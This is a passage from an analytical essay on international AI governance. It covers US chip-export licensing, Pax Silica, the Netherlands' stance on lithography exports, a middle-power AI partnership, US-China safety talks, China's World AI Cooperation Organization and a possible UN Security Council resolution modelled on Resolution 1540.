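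The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before most of it was due to apply, so nobody found out how many governments would have signed. The administration said, among other reasons, that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Those countries included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland, which had protested loudly. None of them had a vote on the rule, but their complaints, along with Nvidia's, may have helped to end it. The change of president was probably at least as important. States can go ahead without the objectors for long only if their own governments still support the regime after an election.

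### Pax Silica and the Dutch exception

In December 2025 the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, a looser group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February.

India's path resembles the one Gruber describes. It was absent from the launch, opposition politicians complained that the government had let India be left out, and it joined about ten weeks later. But the declaration is not binding and does not limit what members can build, so India gave up very little. Its signature does not show that it would join a club that caps training.

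The Netherlands, the only source of the most advanced lithography machines, took part in the launch without signing. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing and said that export controls were for his own country to decide. He also opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to Elbalad News' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. A club that plans to withhold chips can act alone only while its main suppliers, including the Netherlands, agree.

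### A partnership of middle powers

States behind the leaders could also go ahead without the United States and China. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, organised partly through Oxford University, is a plan for building models together rather than licensing them, but its account of what happens to outsiders is close to Gruber's. These countries lost the option of a world without frontier AI without being consulted, and each can now either depend on American or Chinese systems or avoid them and perhaps become poorer and militarily weaker.

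Abecassis and colleagues consider open-weight models an unreliable fallback because they expect security agencies in the leading states to press developers not to release such models as they become more dangerous.

The partnership would start far behind. In October 2025 the United States had AI computing capacity equal to about 1.08 million H100 chips, or roughly 75% of the world's total, and China had 231,000. The other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. That is enough for fewer than three installations of 29,000 chips, and the chips are spread over many sites and already in use. Five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each would have enough for about 17 such installations. But the Europeans would have to buy most of those chips from American companies, so the partnership could go ahead only if the United States let it.

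Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about the supply of AI researchers. They count 87 of the 100 most cited as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This probably overstates how many the partners could draw on, because it includes people who moved to California years ago and may want to stay.

If the partnership did succeed, its members could set safety rules for a developer they owned and test those rules on themselves.

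### The United States and China

The United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. If they agreed on a licensing regime, an excluded state would have no comparable supplier, and Gruber's mechanism would be strongest. So far, their talks have not been about licensing.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first meeting in the United States in September. Later that month Trump and Xi announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange. The White House promised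 it "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026".

Bessent said before the November meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Common tests could one day form the basis of a licence, but sharing methods does not oblige either country to use them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

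Trump and Xi discussed AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation on the same trip.

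It is unclear whether the separate dialogue between officials took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November and described detailed preparations. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had happened. It may have taken place quietly, or the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have replaced it.

On 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry again attacked American export controls, this time calling them a "technological iron curtain" (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). China and the United States are talking about accidents while each tries to get ahead of the other. A channel for reporting incidents could still matter, because a government that has just learned of a near-disaster may be more willing to accept limits. But nothing in the talks so far would leave a third country with the choice Gruber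 describes.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also gone ahead without the United States. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will be based. Its aims include international cooperation and making AI safe, fair and beneficial (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). None of the stated aims involves licensing models or chips.

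The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Belarus, and puts the number of African members at ten. Several of these countries have few other offers, but Brazil and Indonesia are large economies that American companies also want as customers. No evidence links their membership to the American chip-licence requirement that both faced four months later, but the requirement gives both governments another reason to keep a Chinese option open.

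So far the benefits are modest. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). At the same conference Huawei showed a system that links many of its chips to train large models. If Huawei could export such systems in quantity, the organization's members would have a real alternative to American chips.

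Sources disagree about how soon that could happen. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. Both men have an interest in the answer they give. A News also mentions reports that the latest American restrictions have slowed some Chinese models, which suggests that Chinese companies still need foreign chips and would have few to spare for Indonesia or Brazil.

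China may also attach conditions to the AI it supplies. It has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack or were trained on sensitive data. If China restricts its best models as the United States does, a country that joined the Shanghai organization to escape foreign controls might still face them.

### A Security Council mandate

The UN Security Council could act without the objecting states' consent, because its binding decisions apply to every UN member, including those that had no vote. It used this power in April 2004 to adopt Resolution 1540, after the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology. The resolution requires every state to outlaw private trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control exports of related materials.

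India, which was not on the Council, said it would not accept standards that others prescribed. A year later it passed a law that did much of what the resolution required. Pakistan, which was on the Council, also disliked the idea of 15 governments legislating for the world but voted in favour.

A similar resolution for AI could require every state to forbid training above 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence. It would legally bind even a small country that decided to host unlicensed developers. The resolution would need nine of the 15 votes on the Security Council, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it.

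The five permanent members could easily accept the 2004 resolution because it left their own weapons alone. It dealt with people who acted without a state's lawful authority, such as smugglers and terrorists. The leading AI developers are private companies in the United States and China, so both countries would have a strong reason to veto a resolution that limited those companies. A resolution that let each government license whatever it liked would be easier to pass, but it would do little about the most capable models unless it also set a standard for the licences.

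The American position at the UN in September makes a veto almost certain for now. China might want concessions on chips, and Russia might want something in return for its vote, as it did in the weapons talks in Geneva. A narrower resolution would have a better chance. All five permanent members could gain from requiring every state to punish the theft of model weights or their sale to terrorists, and such a rule would give governments some practice in jointly controlling AI. Enforcement would still depend on national governments, many of which were years late in sending the Council the reports it requested under Resolution 1540.

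### Rules written by a few

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, presents his remarks as support for the new body. But his criticism applies to every group in this section, including the new body, which has only 29 members.

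Gruber's argument makes the charge harder to answer because it weakens a defence founders like to use, that a growing membership proves others accept their rules. If some members joined only because the founders had removed the option they preferred, a long list of signatures is weak evidence that the rules are fair.

Supporters of going ahead reply that waiting for every state to agree leaves people unprotected. India and Pakistan have both kept adding to their stocks while the fissile-material talks have been blocked. Without a regime, a few actors still write the rules. Companies in two countries decide which models to release, and people in Zambia or Peru live with the consequences without having agreed to anything. Requiring every state to consent to a safety rule is a poor way to protect those people when companies can expose them to the risk without anyone's consent.

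This reply works much better for some rules than for others. If the United States and China made their own developers pass safety tests before release, they would mostly be restricting themselves. Other countries might have to wait longer for new models, but they would also be safer, so the two governments would have little reason to wait for a world vote. If they refused to sell Zambia chips until it let inspectors in, they would be imposing a burden on a country that had never agreed, to reduce a danger that comes mainly from their own companies. They should at least have to negotiate with the affected countries before doing that.

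Founders can also give newcomers a share of control. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and a country that joined later could vote only if it did substantial research on the continent. India and Brazil sent expeditions and got votes in 1983. That same year Malaysia began a campaign at the United Nations against the treaty, which it saw as a rich countries' club. The members kept the treaty, and Malaysia joined it in 2011.

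Governments could more easily be patient about Antarctica, because nobody lived there and few of them had urgent plans for it. Most poor countries also could not afford to meet the requirements for a vote. An AI club could set easier requirements, such as a working national regulator and permission for inspections, and help states that cannot afford them. If it instead required each voting member to have a frontier AI developer, most countries would never qualify.
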